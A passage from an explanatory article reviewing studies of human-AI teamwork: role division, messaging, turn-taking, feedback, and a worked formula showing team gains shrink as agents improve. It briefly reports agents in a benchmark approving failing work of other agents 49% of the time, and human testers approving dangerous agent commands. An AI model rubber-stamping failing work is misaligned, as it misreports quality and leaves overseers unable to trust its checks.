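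Dividing the work by strength does make sense, though. When the person and the agent both answer the whole question, someone has to choose between their answers, and the hotel reviews show how poor those choices can be. When each does the part they are better at, there are fewer such choices to make. In Ju and Aral's experiment, that would have meant letting the agent write and the person choose the pictures. People seemed to discover some of this themselves. After they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes, but praising a human partner had no such effect.

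An agent can assign the work instead of a person. In *Human Tool* (2026), the agent planned the steps, kept track of constraints, and turned to people for their preferences, intentions and subjective judgements. The group that worked this way performed better, although people did less. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement in a data-science competition, where the successful entrants made the strategic decisions and left routine coding to the agents. It claims that such teams can do better than people or agents alone, but a competition isn't a controlled trial, and the entrants' skill may explain both why they won and why they managed their agents well. Both arrangements suggest that people should spend their time on what the agent can't easily work out.

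An agent can be given a role and still do it badly. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents assigned to check other agents' work had a false-accept rate of 49%, meaning they often approved work that failed the benchmark's own tests.

### How much talk, and when?

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people working with a human partner, but they also made 50% more ads, so they sent about the same number of messages per ad. Their messages contained more instructions and planning and less small talk.

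The content of messages seems to matter more than their number. People whose messages to their agent were more often about the task made more and better ads, while in human pairs, social messages went with higher output. These are correlations, so they don't show that an employee should stop being polite to an agent. People who are comfortable with AI might both write more direct messages and make better ads.

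Adding members to a team can make it do worse when nothing coordinates their work. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found this in 1,482 sessions of data analysis with simulated people. A shared memory, combined with a rule that a particular member had to approve certain actions, improved results, most clearly in teams of three. This was partly because it became clearer who was responsible for what. Simulated people don't get tired of approving things, so real teams might gain less from the approvals.

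The agent's timing also affects how well people work with it. Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts use the same agent in two systems, one where either side could act at any time and one where they had to take turns. Users preferred working without turns in 14 of 20 comparisons for each task. Satisfaction with travel planning was also higher without turns (3.95 out of five, compared with 3.55), but the quality of the plans was barely different (0.84 compared with 0.81). So far, the evidence that people dislike waiting is stronger than the evidence that waiting harms the work.

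In a group, there may be no single right moment for an agent to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked participants in unscripted group chats to judge the timing. It accepts several moments as suitable and treats lasting disagreement between participants as real variation instead of error. An interruption is also more disruptive when several people have to read it. In the branch example with the good judge, the risk must be above 6.1% to justify a question that interrupts three people, compared with 2.4% for one person.

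### Experience and practice

Experience can help people notice an agent's mistakes, but it also gives them firmer ideas about how the work should look. Users in *Collaborative Gym* were least satisfied with the related-work sections, which they rated 3.06 out of five. Many knew the subject well and had strong views on how to organise the papers, so they had to direct the agent step by step. People who analysed data gave a higher rating of 4.06, and they mostly posed new questions while the agent wrote and ran the code. Experts may therefore be less satisfied working with an agent, even when they improve the result.

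In the second analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. They may have had less experience with the task or less reason to care about the result, but the analysis can't separate these explanations.

People can't learn when to trust an agent if nobody tells them how the work turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and found that most of the studies gave participants no such feedback. The studies that did showed somewhat more synergy, though the result is tentative. If it holds up, single-session experiments without feedback underestimate what a practised team could do. It would also strengthen the case for telling reviewers about the planted errors they missed.

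The five-week study suggests that people adjust to what an agent does. Students rated it as more helpful in sessions where it contributed more. Their trust in AI before the course didn't predict their ratings. The agent couldn't remember individual students from one week to the next, so the students had to adapt to it.

### Do the gains shrink as agents improve?

A person has less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes, but she may still change some right answers to wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of tasks that an agent gets right alone. Let *d* be the share of its mistakes that a person finds and fixes, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The team then improves on the agent by

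(1 − *a*) × *d* − *a* × *f*.

As a made-up example, suppose she fixes half of the mistakes, makes 5% of the right answers wrong, and would get 50% of the tasks right by herself.

| Agent alone | Team | Gain over the agent | Gain over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | +17 points | +27 points |
| 80% | 86% | +6 points | +36 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 points | +40.5 points |
| 95% | 92.8% | −2.2 points | +42.8 points |

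As the agent improves, the team's advantage over the person alone grows, while its advantage over the agent alone disappears. A company could truthfully advertise the figures in the last column even if its customers would do better with the agent alone. With the best agent in the table, adding a person helps only if they turn fewer than 2.6% of the agent's right answers into wrong ones.

The first meta-analysis fits this pattern, since teams fell furthest short of their better member when that member was the AI. At the weaker end, *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, now an old model, succeeded at 13.3% of research tasks without human participation and 66.7% with it. But these results come from different tasks and systems. The average shortfall against the better member grew from 0.23 to 0.35 between Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses, although the confidence intervals overlap and the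 experiments are almost entirely different. Neither analysis follows the same people and tasks through several generations of agents.

The three studies of teams also used models that newer ones have surpassed. Ju and Aral ran their experiment in October 2024 and expect AI to get better at choosing images, which would remove the only advantage in quality that human pairs had.

The calculation assumes that the person reviews everything with the same care. It may be better to involve her only where she has an advantage. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested this with a task in which either the agent or a human could have the shorter route. Models that were nearly perfect alone mostly moved by themselves when their route was at least as short, but involved the human much more often when hers was shorter. Less capable models were less selective. A more capable agent might therefore need people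 less often and also choose better moments to involve them.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including even if she lowers the average score, as long as she prevents rare but very harmful errors. That is a reasonable defence of a team that scores 92.8% instead of 95%, but it needs evidence that she does prevent them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so this can't be taken for granted.

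The gains from collaboration that seem most likely to last come from people knowing what they want. A more capable agent can find better flights, but it can't tell from them whether the traveller would rather arrive rested or save money. Much of the benefit in *Collaborative Gym* probably came from this kind of information. A better agent would need fewer messages to get it, and might learn some of it from past trips, so the collaboration could be much shorter and just as valuable.
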